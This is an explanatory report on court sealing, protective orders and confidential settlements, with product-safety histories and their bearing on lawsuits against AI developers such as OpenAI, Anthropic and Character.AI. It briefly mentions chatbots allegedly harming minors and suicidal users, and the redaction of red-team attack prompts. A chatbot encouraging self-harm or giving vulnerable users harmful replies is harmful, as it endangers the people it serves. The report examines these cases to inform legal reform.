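On July 1, 2026, Engstrom's *Suggestion for a New Federal Rule of Civil Procedure* (2026) proposed a new rule and offered the study as an answer to the committee's doubts. Supporters followed in August, including the public-interest law organization Public Justice, in *Support for Professor Freeman Engstrom's Suggestion for a New Federal Rule* (2026), and Volokh, in another *Suggestion for a New Federal Rule of Civil Procedure* (2026). The committee scheduled a meeting for October 21, according to Lawyers for Civil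 Justice's *Advisory Committee on Civil Rules meeting*. Even a proposal the committee likes usually takes two or three years to become a rule, so this one would probably come too late for most current AI cases.

### What judges have kept hidden

Docket studies show how often judges seal documents but not what the documents contain. In 2019, Reuters tried to find out by examining 115 of the largest product liability MDLs from the previous 20 years, which together included nearly 250,000 death and injury claims.

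Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) found evidence concerning public health or safety under seal in about half of 115 multidistrict litigations (MDLs). In 85% of those cases, the judge had given no reason for the secrecy. In at least 31 of the MDLs, judges had sealed entire arguments about the strength of the evidence. The reporters couldn't read most of the sealed material, so they relied on unredacted passages and other public court papers that described it. They counted an MDL only when it was clear that the material concerned public health or safety.

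This method errs in both directions. Claimants' lawyers probably wrote many of the descriptions, and they have an incentive to make evidence sound alarming. The reporters would also have missed any safety evidence that no public document described. The results are therefore better evidence of how rarely judges gave reasons than of how many real dangers they concealed.

Reuters also found sealed material in at least 65% of federal product liability cases, compared with 3% in the later study of all civil cases. Much of the difference probably comes from multidistrict litigation, where one sealing order can cover thousands of lawsuits. Arthur Miller, who had argued in 1991 that no data showed court secrecy harmed the public, told Reuters that its analysis helped supply the missing data.

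#### The Remington rifle

In 1988, 13-year-old Brock Aleksich was holding a Remington Model 700 rifle in Butte, Montana, when it fired and hit his brother Brent in both legs. The boys' case went to federal court, where a judge sealed the record, including evidence that Remington had known for decades about a defect in the rifle. The public couldn't even see the names of the parties, because the court had listed the case as "Sealed v. Sealed".

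In October 2000, 85 miles away, Barb Barber released the safety on her own Model 700 to unload it. The rifle fired and killed her nine-year-old son, Gus. She insisted her hand had been nowhere near the trigger. The Barbers had never heard of the Aleksich case. A judge unsealed part of the Aleksich file in 2012 at the request of Gus's father, Rich.

Two years later, a judge in Missouri refused to seal a large set of Remington's documents. They showed that the company had known since the late 1940s that the trigger was defective. Reuters reports that accidental shootings blamed on the defect had killed nearly 200 people before the documents became public. The company then recalled the rifles.

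Rich Barber believes that without the secrecy Gus might be alive. He could well be right, although the seal hadn't hidden the problem completely. Twelve days after Gus died, a local newspaper ran a story about a growing number of accidents with the rifle. Readers could still blame those accidents on careless owners, but the company's own records would have been much harder to dismiss. A family that had read about those records could have replaced the trigger or stopped using the gun.

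#### OxyContin in West Virginia

In 2001, West Virginia became the first state to sue Purdue Pharma over the painkiller OxyContin. The state accused the company of persuading doctors that the drug was less addictive than other opioids because one dose gave steady relief for 12 hours. Purdue handed over thousands of pages of memos, marketing plans and notes from sales calls under a protective order.

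When Purdue asked Judge Booker Stephens to dismiss the case, the state filed some of these documents in reply. The two sides had agreed to keep them secret, and Stephens sealed them without examining them or giving the reason that state law required. He later told Reuters, "This case was sealed because both sides agreed and asked me to seal it." In 2004 he ruled that the evidence could convince a jury that Purdue's sales pitch was full of dangerous lies. Purdue settled almost immediately for $10 million, and the documents stayed in a courthouse vault.

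At least 16 other judges let parties seal Purdue's internal documents without explanation. The evidence came out in 2016, when the *Los Angeles Times* reported on leaked copies. The documents showed that the drug often wore off early, and that when doctors raised concerns, Purdue's sales staff advised them to prescribe stronger doses. According to Reuters, 245,000 people had died of overdoses in the 12 years since Stephens's ruling.

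Earlier disclosure would have prevented only some of those deaths, and nobody knows how many. Many people died from other opioids, including heroin, although some of them had started on prescription pills. Publicity also didn't always change how doctors behaved. In 2007 Purdue paid $600 million to resolve criminal charges that it had misled people about how easily they could abuse OxyContin, and three executives pleaded guilty, but sales of the drug passed $2 billion the next year.

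But that case was about abuse, not whether the drug worked for 12 hours in patients who took it as directed. A doctor who knew that the drug often wore off early might have switched a patient to something else instead of raising the dose. Representative Katherine Clark, who has investigated the epidemic, thinks doctors would have written fewer prescriptions and fewer insurers would have paid for them, which seems likely. Purdue disputes the premise, saying it gave the Food and Drug Administration all the information the agency required and that OxyContin is safe and effective when taken every 12 hours.

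The effect on other lawsuits is clearer. After the newspaper's report, Stephens began releasing the records to news organizations, and many later suits against Purdue cited them. Regulators have also acted on court documents. In 2017 the federal highway safety agency opened an investigation into Goodyear motor home tires, and said it could do so partly because an Arizona judge had released the company's records.

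Disclosure might protect people even faster from a dangerous chatbot than from a dangerous rifle or drug, because developers can change a chatbot for every user within days, while Remington's customers had to send in their guns.

### Sealing requests from AI developers

The most detailed ruling so far on an AI developer's internal documents comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case brought by authors. Both sides asked to seal so much that the first judge denied every pending request, then let them try again with narrower redactions. In January 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reviewed the remaining requests, often line by line, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026).

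She generally let Anthropic hide exact quantities of training data, detailed prices and computer file paths, but she released rough totals, old user numbers and old computing costs. She also refused to seal much of a strategy memo, partly because it was over two years old and the AI industry "touts itself as flying at warp speed".

An internal experiment on the value of training with books was probably the closest document in the case to a safety test. The judge sealed some pages entirely, released others, and sealed only the graphs on two pages. She thought Anthropic's extra redactions on one page were meant to obscure an important point about whether it had copied the books willfully.

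The same approach would favor people who sue over safety. By the time a lawsuit reaches summary judgment, the developer has often replaced the model, so most of its old test results have little commercial value. Claimants could also argue that those results are central to the case. That would distinguish it from *Bartz*, where Martínez-Olguín allowed every redaction in a May 2024 document about evaluations partly because the details mattered less to the plaintiffs' claims.

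The public still had to wait to read the disputed passages. The authors' expert had signed a declaration containing some of them in March 2025, and the two sides had agreed to settle by the time of the ruling. Martínez-Olguín also granted all the remaining requests to seal filings about discovery disputes, because sealing those required only good cause.

Other judges are stricter about sealing filings in discovery disputes. In July 2025, in the New York copyright litigation, Judge Wang refused to seal parts of filings about whether OpenAI had to preserve evidence. OpenAI had said those parts contained "highly sensitive technological markers that pose data security threats", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shield 'Sensitive' Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025).

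#### The Tumbler Ridge order

The ruling on December 3, 2026 that most of Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations should become public was a bigger defeat for OpenAI. The company gave three reasons for secrecy, and Judge Corley rejected all of them:

- **The Canadian police investigation.** The police knew about OpenAI's request but took no position on it, and British Columbia's government, which is suing OpenAI, opposed sealing.
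- **Privacy law in British Columbia.** The requests had been pending for more than a month, and no person or public body there had claimed a privacy interest.
- **The Stored Communications Act**, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic messages. OpenAI hadn't shown that it applies to ChatGPT, or to the second account that Van Rootselaar opened after the company closed the first, as Global News reports.

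Corley also thought a blanket seal was "particularly inappropriate" because journalists had already revealed much of what the conversations said, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI can no longer keep a school shooter's disturbing ChatGPT logs secret* (2026). The magazine's own earlier investigation, which published that material, therefore made it easier to get the full conversations released.

The judge refused the plaintiffs' request to redact sexual content that might involve a minor. According to CityNews, she refused because ChatGPT's replies to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the lawsuits. She allowed the plaintiffs' proposed redactions of practical advice on making explosives and other weapons. A judge would probably also allow the redaction of working attack prompts in a red-team report.

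Infobae reports that the complaints are due on December 8. The two sides, however, have seven days from the order to discuss redactions to the exhibit with the full conversations, and another 14 days to file a joint request. If they use all of that time, they will file on December 24, and Corley will then have to rule on the request.

The ruling is encouraging for people who want to see internal safety documents, but it doesn't settle how judges will treat a test report. OpenAI cited privacy and a police investigation as reasons for sealing, and nobody with a direct interest in either supported its request. A developer trying to seal a test report would probably claim trade secrets, which courts accept more readily. Chat logs could also be harder to unseal when the user is alive and objects.

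#### Musk's case against OpenAI

People can also learn from unsealed filings about documents they didn't know existed. The copyright plaintiffs learned of Greg Brockman's notebook from filings in Elon Musk's lawsuit, and might never have known to ask for it if those filings had stayed sealed.

Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026. A family suing over ChatGPT can quote what witnesses said in open court, and read the exhibits shown there, without asking OpenAI to lift a protective order. But the trial was about OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business, so the lawyers had little reason to present most of the company's safety tests.

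## Confidential settlements and the isolation of claimants

Musk's lawsuit reached trial, but most lawsuits end in a settlement, a contract in which the company pays and the claimant drops the case. The two sides usually sign it in private and tell the court only that the case is over, so no judge checks whether the settlement's secrecy is justified. But a judge usually has to approve settlements made on behalf of children.

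Critics say that secret settlements isolate claimants. Claimants are isolated when people harmed in the same way can't learn of or use one another's evidence. This can happen because:

- they don't know that the same product harmed anyone else
- they know about other cases but can't get the evidence from them
- the lawyer who knows the most about the product has agreed not to take their case

A family can learn from a news report that a chatbot harmed other people, but the report won't give them the company's test results or an experienced lawyer.

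### What the contracts require

*Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual terms of these agreements. Nearly all forbid at least one side from revealing the amount. Many also forbid the claimant from discussing what happened, with a fixed penalty for each breach ($750,000 in one case). Only some make an exception for testimony required by a court or a subpoena. A court can generally compel the testimony even without an exception, but a lawyer has to know about an earlier claimant before sending a subpoena.

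A confidentiality clause is most effective when the parties settle before anyone sues. Once a family files a complaint, the document normally stays on the public docket, where other people can find it if they know where to look.

Protective orders often require claimants to return or destroy the company's documents when a case ends, and a settlement can extend this to the claimant's own material. The former Fox News host Bill O'Reilly's settlements with two women who had accused him of harassment required them to hand over all their evidence, including recordings and diaries. One of them also had to promise to call the evidence counterfeit if it became public. A similar clause in a chatbot case could require parents to give up the conversations they had copied from their child's phone.

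A company can also try to pay the claimant's lawyer not to bring any more cases. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.6(b) bars lawyers from offering or making such an agreement as part of a settlement, and most states have adopted a version of the rule. In 2000 the association's ethics committee added that lawyers may promise not to reveal what they learned in a case, but generally may not promise never to use it for a later client. This helps later clients less if a protective order limits the documents to one lawsuit. A lawyer who has read a damaging safety evaluation could probably request the same kind of document in the next case, but couldn't quote the first one to justify the request.

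Some lawyers have broken the ban. In 2007 the Florida Supreme Court disbarred a lawyer whose firm had settled claims over a DuPont fungicide and secretly accepted about $6.4 million more for agreeing not to sue DuPont over it again. Companies can also get much the same result by settling with all of a firm's clients at once. Merck's $4.85 billion settlement over the painkiller Vioxx, also in 2007, required participating lawyers to recommend it to every eligible client and, as far as ethics rules allowed, to stop representing anyone who refused.

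A Stanford Law School policy brief (2026) acknowledges that academics can't say how many claims settle with non-disclosure terms or what those terms typically are. The best evidence of secrecy's effects therefore comes from cases in which the secret information later became public, though these are probably not typical.

### Eleven asbestos cases

In 1933 the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville faced eleven lawsuits in New Jersey's federal court from former employees with asbestosis, a lung disease caused by asbestos dust. Their lawyer offered to settle all the cases cheaply. According to board minutes discussed in a letter by Kilbourne (1980), a lawyer for later asbestos victims, Johns-Manville's lawyers advised paying about $30,000, or roughly $2,700 per case, and getting a written promise from the workers' lawyer not to "directly or indirectly participate" in new actions against the company.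 The board authorized the company's president to settle, and the cases ended in 1934.

This was a clear attempt at a lawyer buyout, decades before the bar association banned them. But the minutes mention no silence clause or court order, and the complaints stayed in the court's files, where Kilbourne found them more than 45 years later. A 1938 textbook had linked a study of asbestosis to lawsuits, and he knew the study began in 1929. He guessed that someone must have sued by then, probably in the federal court nearest the company's largest plant, and called the clerk.

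The buyout didn't stop other lawyers either. Workers at the company's plant in Waukegan, Illinois filed about a dozen suits in 1934.

Other causes probably did more than the 1933 settlement to isolate later victims. *Coping with insidious injuries* (Calhoun and Hiller, 1988) points out that the origin of a disease is hard to recognize when it has a long latency period, scattered victims and other possible causes. A worker who fell ill 20 years after leaving the plant might never have suspected asbestos. The industry also hid what it knew. In 1977 claimants' lawyers obtained letters from the 1930s in which asbestos executives discussed keeping information about the disease out of print. By then thousands of people were ill, and the letters became important evidence in their lawsuits. The settlement probably contributed mainly by ending eleven cases before a trial could publicize them.

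### The motor home tire

Goodyear made the G159 tire from 1996 to 2003. It first sold the tire for delivery vans, which make short, slow trips, and later for large motor homes, which travel fast for hours. In a 1996 test the tire got much hotter than 200°F under conditions that matched driving at 75 miles per hour, according to a letter from NHTSA (2022), the federal highway safety agency. A Goodyear engineer later testified that temperatures above 200°F could cause the tread to separate.

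The Haeger family needed exactly this kind of evidence. In June 2003 a G159 failed on their motor home, which swerved off an Arizona highway and overturned, seriously injuring all four of them. They sued in 2005 and asked for all of Goodyear's test records. The Ninth Circuit's *Haeger v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co* (2016) recounts what the company did next:

- In 2006 it produced only a set of government-required tests, run at 30 miles per hour.
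- In April 2007 its lawyer told the judge that it had answered every outstanding request, although he already had high-speed tests that the family hadn't seen.
- In May 2007 it questioned the family's expert under oath while he still believed that no high-speed tests existed. It produced them a month later.
- In October 2007 its lawyer assured the judge that there were no other tests. In fact there were several, including tests of how hot the tire got.

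The family settled on the first day of trial, in April 2010, apparently for a small fraction of what the case was worth.

Two months later their lawyer, David Kurtz, read on a safety blog that Goodyear had disclosed heat and speed tests in a Florida case, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Is Goodyear Headed for NHTSA Sanctions?* The jury in that case had awarded $5.6 million. One lawyer coordinated Goodyear's defense in all the G159 cases, so the company, unlike the families, knew what each family had seen.

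The trial judge ordered Goodyear and two of its lawyers to pay $2.7 million. The award did not survive in that form, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that such sanctions can cover only costs that the misconduct caused, as K&L Gates' *Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co. v. Haeger* summarizes. The trial judge also ordered Goodyear to file her ruling in every new G159 case, unless the court hearing it excused the company, so that claimants would know which tests to request. This remedy for claimants' isolation costs little, and a judge could use it against any company caught hiding safety tests.

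Goodyear isolated the Haegers by breaking the discovery rules, but court orders and settlements kept the wider pattern hidden. According to Jalopnik's *Goodyear Knew Of Dangerous RV Tire Failures For Over 20 Years*, Kurtz alleged in court papers that Goodyear's settlements barred victims from sharing evidence even with one another. By January 2017 he had made Goodyear disclose 41 lawsuits and an estimated 98 deaths and injuries.

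NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2022), explains that protective orders and confidential settlements had also kept claimants from sending their data to the agency, and that the law hadn't required Goodyear to report many of the claims. After a court released the records, NHTSA investigated, and in 2022 Goodyear recalled about 173,000 tires. Goodyear had stopped making them 19 years earlier, and NHTSA thinks the company had known of the defect for 20 years. Goodyear still denies that the tires were defective, according to CBS News.

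Goodyear's conduct wasn't unique. In an earlier case that the Ninth Circuit discusses, a dead man's family sued a gun manufacturer and lost after the company told the jury that it had never seen its pistol fire when dropped. The family's lawyer later learned that the company had disclosed tests in which the pistol did fire during an unrelated lawsuit, and the family got a new trial.

### The GM ignition switch

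Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died in 2010 when her Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a Georgia highway. Her parents sued General Motors. In December 2011 a state judge approved a protective order that both sides had requested. The parents' lawyer and an engineer then worked out that the car's ignition switch was defective and that GM had quietly fitted a better one to newer Cobalts. The order kept the Meltons from sharing GM's documents, as Engstrom and colleagues recount in their study of protective orders. GM recalled 2.6 million vehicles in 2014, and the switch was eventually linked to 124 deaths.

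The order can't be blamed for all 124 deaths, because some occurred before December 2011. Its effect also depends on when the parents' side understood the defect, since it couldn't hide what nobody outside GM had discovered. Kevin Vincent, then NHTSA's chief lawyer, says the agency could have acted sooner if it had seen the evidence. He is probably right, but the agency could have acted at most about two years sooner. The settlement mattered even less, since the Meltons signed it in September 2013, five months before the recall began.

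GM itself stayed silent for much longer. It had changed the switch years earlier without changing the part number, which made the change hard for outsiders to notice. Federal law requires a car company to notify NHTSA of a defect within five working days of when it knew or should have known about it.

These histories suggest that a company usually conceals a danger first, and that court orders and settlements then prolong the concealment. They are a secondary cause but still harmful, because disclosure even months earlier could have saved the last people to die in a recalled car.

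### How claimants find one another

Many claimants aren't isolated, because their cases are part of a large coordinated proceeding. The judge in such a proceeding usually appoints a steering committee of claimants' lawyers, which puts the company's documents in a shared database called a depository and questions the main witnesses for everyone. Other lawyers can use this work, and typically pay for it with a small share of what their clients win. For example, a family whose lawyer has never sued a drug company can start with millions of pages that specialists have already searched.

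Coordinated cases can also inform the public. In the national opioid litigation, local governments' lawsuits led to the release of a confidential federal database showing where companies had sent prescription painkillers. Journalists and researchers used it to find out which companies had shipped the most pills to the worst-affected towns.

Lawyers also share evidence without a judge's help. The Attorneys Information Exchange Group collects material on vehicle defects for its members. Paula Lawlor, a researcher for claimants' lawyers in California, built her own library on GM vehicles whose roofs collapsed in rollovers, partly from documents that lawyers around the country sent her. Reuters reports that these included 1980s test results showing that stronger roofs reduced injuries. Lawlor's work helped a paralyzed man win $15.4 million in 2001.

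But dozens of lawyers had seen much of the same evidence over the previous decade and accepted orders that kept it secret. One of them, Garo Mardirossian, persuaded a judge in 2004 to let him share the documents with NHTSA and safety advocates. He estimates the effort cost his firm about $100,000 in staff time. Lawlor delivered more than 1,000 pages to the agency, which doubled its roof strength requirement in 2009. NHTSA was already considering a stricter rule, so nobody can say how much difference the documents made. Informal sharing worked well for the lawyers in the network, but it took many years to help anyone else.

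#### The social media cases

The lawsuits over social media addiction are the best recent evidence against the idea that secrecy isolates claimants. Thousands of young people, parents and school districts have sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap in coordinated proceedings in California state and federal courts. Many sued after a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research in 2021, so they knew from the start that they weren't alone and that the company had studied its products' effects on teenagers.

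Discovery then produced much more. In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, Meta found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed. The public learned of the study in November 2025 from a legal brief in the federal cases. In the first California trial, jurors heard about Project Myst, a survey in which Meta found that parental supervision did little to stop teenagers' compulsive use. The jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March 2026.

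Claimants could use this research only because several conditions held. Meta had done the studies and kept the results. One protective order covered all the state cases, so the claimants' lawyers could share what Meta produced. Their firms could afford years of discovery, and the case went to trial in open court.

TikTok and Snap were defendants in the same case but settled shortly before the trial on undisclosed terms. The jurors therefore spent weeks on Meta's and YouTube's documents and much less time on TikTok's and Snap's. Other claimants in the coordinated cases can still use what those two companies produced, which a family suing alone couldn't do after a settlement. Coordination largely solved the problem for claimants, but the public still needed a trial to see the documents.

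Lawyers who sue over ChatGPT in San Francisco could benefit in the same way, because the 33 coordinated suits there are public and the claimants' lawyers will work together. Families in other courts and people harmed by less famous chatbots are the most likely to pursue their claims alone.

### Why claimants agree

Claimants often want secrecy themselves. A family may not want strangers to read about a child's last months. Dozens of claimants' lawyers told Reuters that they accept secrecy mainly because of their duty to their clients.

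In *Information for the Common Good in Mass Torts* (2021), Elizabeth Chamblee Burch and Alexandra Lahav call the information that lawsuits uncover a common good. It is useful to everyone, but the parties can also sell it for what Burch and Lahav call a "secrecy premium", as a review in the legal journal Jotwell explains.

The economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum have modeled this trade in several papers, starting with *Hush Money* (1999). In a simplified version, a family has a 60% chance of winning $1 million at trial, and a trial would cost each side $100,000. On average, going to trial would leave the family with $500,000 and cost the company $700,000. Both sides would prefer any settlement between those amounts to a trial. Suppose they settle at the midpoint, $600,000.

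Now suppose the same product harmed ten other people who don't know it. If the company's documents become public, through a trial or after an open settlement, all ten will sue. Each suit will cost the company $200,000, with $150,000 going to compensation and $50,000 to legal costs. To keep the documents secret, the company would now pay the family up to $2.7 million. If the two sides split the difference again, the family gets $1.6 million.

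| | Open settlement | Secret settlement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The family receives | $600,000 | $1.6 million |
| The ten other people receive | $1.5 million | Nothing |
| The company spends in total | $2.6 million | $1.6 million |

Secrecy makes the family and the company each $1 million better off, largely at the expense of ten people who have no say in the contract. A lawyer who takes a third of the settlement earns about $533,000 instead of $200,000.

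If the law banned secrecy, the family would lose the extra $1 million, but both sides would still prefer $600,000 to a trial. The model therefore predicts that most cases would still settle, but for less. The company would refuse to settle, however, if a win at trial would persuade the other ten not to sue. A trial would then cost it $1.9 million on average, while an open settlement would cost $2 million plus whatever it paid the family.

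In a later paper, *Secrecy and Safety* (2005), Daughety and Reinganum found that secret settlements make products less safe on average, because a company that can hide harm has less reason to prevent it. But customers who suspect this may buy less, so some companies would profit from committing to openness if someone could cheaply verify that they kept their word.

The model probably fits an obscure product better than it fits ChatGPT. With dozens of public lawsuits and constant news coverage, OpenAI can't do much to stop people from learning that others claim to have been harmed. It might still pay a lot to keep one damaging test report from the lawyers in the other cases.

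Some claimants refuse to accept secrecy as a condition of settlement. The families of nine people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School settled with the insurers of Remington, which made the gunman's rifle, for $73 million in February 2022, and insisted on the right to publish thousands of pages of Remington's internal documents. Their lawyer said they could have settled sooner without that demand. Burch and Lahav doubt that one rule would suit every case and want judges to tailor secrecy to the public interest involved. That seems sensible for protective orders, but judges can't do the same for private settlement agreements that are never filed in court.

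### What happens when the law limits secrecy

Secret settlements rarely involve a sealed court record. *The Hunt for Sealed Settlement Agreements* (Reagan, 2006) reports a Federal Judicial Center search of 288,846 federal civil cases that ended in 2001 or 2002. The search found sealed settlement agreements in 1,270 cases (0.44%), with a rate of 0.82% in personal injury cases. The seal usually hid only the amount, and anyone could still read the complaint.

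The study is good evidence that courts seldom seal settlements, but it can't show how many settlements are secret, because most are never filed in court. A ban on sealing settlements, like the one South Carolina's federal court adopted in 2002, therefore doesn't affect most of them.

California went further with the STAND Act, which took effect in January 2019. It bans settlement terms that hide the facts of sexual harassment, assault or sex discrimination claims once someone has filed a case. The settlement amount can stay secret, and so can the claimant's identity if the claimant requests it. Opponents warned that defendants would stop settling and that victims would stop coming forward.

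Engstrom and colleagues analyzed more than 250,000 cases filed in Los Angeles. They compared changes in the cases the law covered with changes in two other groups: discrimination cases based on traits such as race or age, and other employment cases.

| | Covered cases in 2018 | Change compared with other discrimination cases | Change compared with other employment cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
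| Cases filed per month | About 90 | 7 fewer | 11 fewer |
| Share lasting at least 18 months | 40% | Almost none | 5 points higher |
| Docket entries in the first 18 months | 43.5 | 1.8 fewer | 1.9 fewer |

Only the drop of 11 cases and the rise of 5 points were statistically significant. In interviews, about two dozen lawyers on both sides said that cases still settled, for similar or larger amounts, and that many victims were relieved to be able to speak.

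The first of these results fits the model, but the second doesn't, because the model predicts smaller settlements. One explanation is that employers can still keep the amounts secret, which may be what many of them care about most. Another is that two dozen interviews are too few to detect a modest fall.

The groups were already diverging in 2018, before the law took effect, so the study provides little evidence about small changes. It provides much stronger evidence against the prediction that settlement would collapse. Filings may have dropped because the law worked, but the ban starts only when someone files a case, so some employers may instead have paid for silence before that point.

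The effect of a similar law on product cases is harder to predict. A harassment settlement usually hides one person's conduct from a limited number of other victims, whereas a settlement over a chatbot could hide a test result that matters to thousands of users. The company therefore has more to lose from openness and might fight harder. California could test this by applying the same rule to claims of death or serious injury, while still letting families keep the amount and their names private. The evidence from Los Angeles suggests this would be reasonably safe.

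### The Character.AI settlements

The STAND Act doesn't cover ordinary injury claims against AI companies. In January 2026 Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI, agreed to settle lawsuits by families in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. Google and the founders of Character Technologies were also defendants. The best-known case was Megan Garcia's, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The parties didn't disclose the terms, and no court had decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused his death.

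Much of the families' evidence was already public. Their complaints quote conversations between the children and the chatbots, and anyone can use the reasoning in the judge's May 2025 ruling in Garcia's case. But Garcia told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that she hadn't been allowed to see her son's final messages, because the company claimed they were trade secrets.

The settlements ended the chance that a trial would show what the company's employees knew about the risks to children, what they tested, and why they released the product when they did. Because the terms are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the families' lawyers kept any of the company's internal documents, had to return them, or never received the important ones.

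Another family that wants to sue Character.AI would therefore know that others have sued before. It could probably find an experienced lawyer, since the firms that brought these cases are still suing AI companies. But it would have to request the company's safety tests again and might have to fight over each one.

Florida's public hazard law might help a little. Besides limiting court orders, it voids any part of a contract that conceals a public hazard, and it lets journalists and others with a substantial interest challenge such a provision. If Garcia's settlement contains a silence clause, a reporter could use the law to challenge it, but would first have to prove that the chatbot was a public hazard, without the documents that would best show it.

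## Researchers and public archives of company documents

A researcher who wants to study Character.AI's safety tests can't request them through discovery, as another family with a claim against the company could, because the researcher has nothing to sue over. Lawsuits still give researchers three ways to read a company's internal documents: working for one side as an expert, asking a court to release the documents, and reading what someone else has already released.

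### What an expert may not publish

Experts in lawsuits see the most internal documents, but they have to promise not to publish what they learn. In the litigation over Eli Lilly's antipsychotic drug Zyprexa, for example, the protective order required experts who wanted to read Lilly's confidential documents to agree not to disclose them "in any form whatsoever" and to use the information only for the litigation. Patients had alleged in about 30,000 lawsuits that Lilly failed to warn them adequately that the drug could cause obesity and diabetes. Under the order, a doctor who found unpublished trial results in the documents couldn't cite them in a journal, paraphrase them or add them to an analysis of other companies' trials.

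If another court subpoenaed the documents, the expert had to notify Lilly in writing and give it a reasonable opportunity to object before handing anything over.

The order also let people challenge a confidentiality marking, as Judge Jack Weinstein explained in *Memorandum, Final Judgment, Order & Injunction* (2007). Challengers had to list the documents by number, and Lilly had 20 days to respond. If the two sides couldn't agree, Lilly had 45 days from the challenge to ask the judge to keep the documents confidential, and had to prove that they qualified. If Lilly missed the deadline, the documents lost their protection. Outsiders could use this procedure with the court's permission, whereas the order in the authors' case against OpenAI lets only parties challenge a marking.

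### The Zyprexa leak

David Egilman, a doctor who often testified for injured workers and consumers, became an expert for the Zyprexa patients in 2006. When he signed the order that November, he added an exception for cases where "release is needed to protect public health". The law firm that had hired him rejected this exception but accepted a vaguer one after he explained that he wanted to be free to testify if Congress or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) subpoenaed him. He eventually received about half a million documents.

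Egilman wanted the press to see them. Alex Berenson, a *New York Times* reporter, suggested that he contact James Gottstein, an Alaska lawyer who campaigned for psychiatric patients' rights. Cudahy (2010), in *Eli Lilly & Co. v. James B. Gottstein*, and Weinstein describe what happened next:

- **November 28, 2006:** Egilman called Gottstein and told him about the documents and the protective order.
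- **December 5:** Gottstein filed papers to join an Alaska guardianship case. He didn't know whether the patient had ever taken Zyprexa.
- **December 6:** He obtained a subpoena for Egilman's documents on Zyprexa and 14 other drugs, due on December 20. Egilman faxed it to Lilly's general counsel but didn't tell the firm that had hired him.
- **December 11:** Gottstein obtained a second subpoena with an earlier deadline. Neither man told Lilly about it.
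- **December 12:** Egilman started sending the documents, and Gottstein passed them on to Berenson and others.
- **December 17:** The *Times* published the first of several front-page articles. It reported that the company's executives had not told doctors all they knew about how the drug could lead to obesity and raise blood sugar.

Lilly denied withholding the information. In February 2007 Weinstein ordered Egilman, Gottstein and several people who still had copies to return them and stop distributing them. The order did not apply to the *Times*, and it let everyone keep discussing what had already come out. An earlier order had also barred several websites from posting the documents. The EFF, a digital rights group representing a contributor to one of the sites, called that ban an unconstitutional prior restraint. Weinstein dropped it because he thought blocking five of the internet's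 millions of websites would be fruitless.

Gottstein appealed. He had never signed the protective order, and he said he had acted independently for his client. In his 2007 *Response of James B. Gottstein to Eli Lilly and Company's Request*, he also argued that Lilly had received proper notice and failed to object in time. The Alliance for Human Research Protection (2007), a campaign group whose website the earlier order had covered, argued that Lilly never had good cause to keep the documents confidential, because they showed that it had concealed serious side effects.

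The Second Circuit upheld the injunction in 2010. It agreed with Weinstein that the subpoenas were a sham and that Gottstein had knowingly helped Egilman break the order. Judge Richard Cudahy reasoned that courts can stop outsiders from helping to break such orders, because otherwise any expert could quickly spread confidential documents through a friend and deal with the penalties later. He treated whether Lilly had marked too many documents confidential as a separate question. Anyone who thought the markings were wrong could have challenged them.

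Weinstein had also pointed out that the order protected patients, whose medical records were among the confidential material. But he declined to decide whether the leak left the public better off.

The courts seem right about the procedure. Egilman knew which documents worried him, so he could have listed their numbers, and he called Gottstein only two weeks after signing the order. But a challenge could have taken many months. Even if he had won, the documents would have stayed confidential until Lilly's time to appeal ran out, while doctors kept prescribing the drug.

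In September 2008 Weinstein himself unsealed some of the documents, in a related case brought by insurers, pension funds and unions. He cited "the health of hundreds of thousands of people", according to *Judge to Unseal Documents on the Eli Lilly Drug Zyprexa* (Walsh, 2008, republished by CorpWatch). The leak had made information public about 21 months earlier. It may also have helped bring about the unsealing, because insurers, unions, medical researchers and other publications formally asked for the documents only after the *Times* articles. Gottstein said that many other documents remained hidden. Egilman paid Lilly $100,000 over the leak, according to The Disinformation Chronicle's *We must reform the law to force corporate documents into the public*.

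An expert in a chatbot case could face the same choice. If a test report marked confidential showed that a model still in use encouraged suicidal users, the lawful route would be to challenge the marking and ask the court for an urgent ruling. A better protective order would let the expert send the report to a regulator immediately.

### Asking a court to release documents

Outsiders can also intervene in a lawsuit, which means joining it for a limited purpose such as challenging secrecy. They rarely do, partly because they need a lawyer and have to argue about documents they haven't read.

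In 2009, the journal *PLOS Medicine* and the *New York Times* won public access to internal documents from the drug company Wyeth. Women had sued Wyeth after two studies linked its hormone therapy, Prempro, to heart disease, stroke and breast cancer. The documents showed that Wyeth had hired companies to ghostwrite medical articles for academics to publish under their own names. A blanket protective order from July 2005 had kept this from the public and even from the FDA.

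The two publications and the plaintiffs together persuaded the judge that the documents didn't qualify as confidential under Rule 26(c), according to The Incidental Economist's *Confidentiality in Drug and Medical Device Litigation*. The plaintiffs' support probably helped a lot, because their lawyers had already read the documents. The publications also had lawyers from Public Justice. The *Times* then reported that paid ghostwriters had played a major role in 26 papers published from 1998 to 2005 that supported hormone therapy.

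A researcher who wants an AI developer's safety tests could copy this approach by asking the claimants' lawyers to support a request to release the tests. The lawyers couldn't reveal what they showed, but could list the relevant documents for the judge. Lawyers have little incentive to do this unless publicity helps their clients.

### What the documents added to medical research

*Confidentiality Orders and Public Interest in Drug and Medical Device Litigation* (Egilman, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2020) reviews the rules on confidentiality and examples of successful challenges to it. The lead author, Alexander Egilman, is David Egilman's son. The table shows what documents from four sets of cases revealed, according to the summary by Patrick Malone Law, a firm that represents injured patients.

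| Product | What the documents revealed |
| --- | --- |
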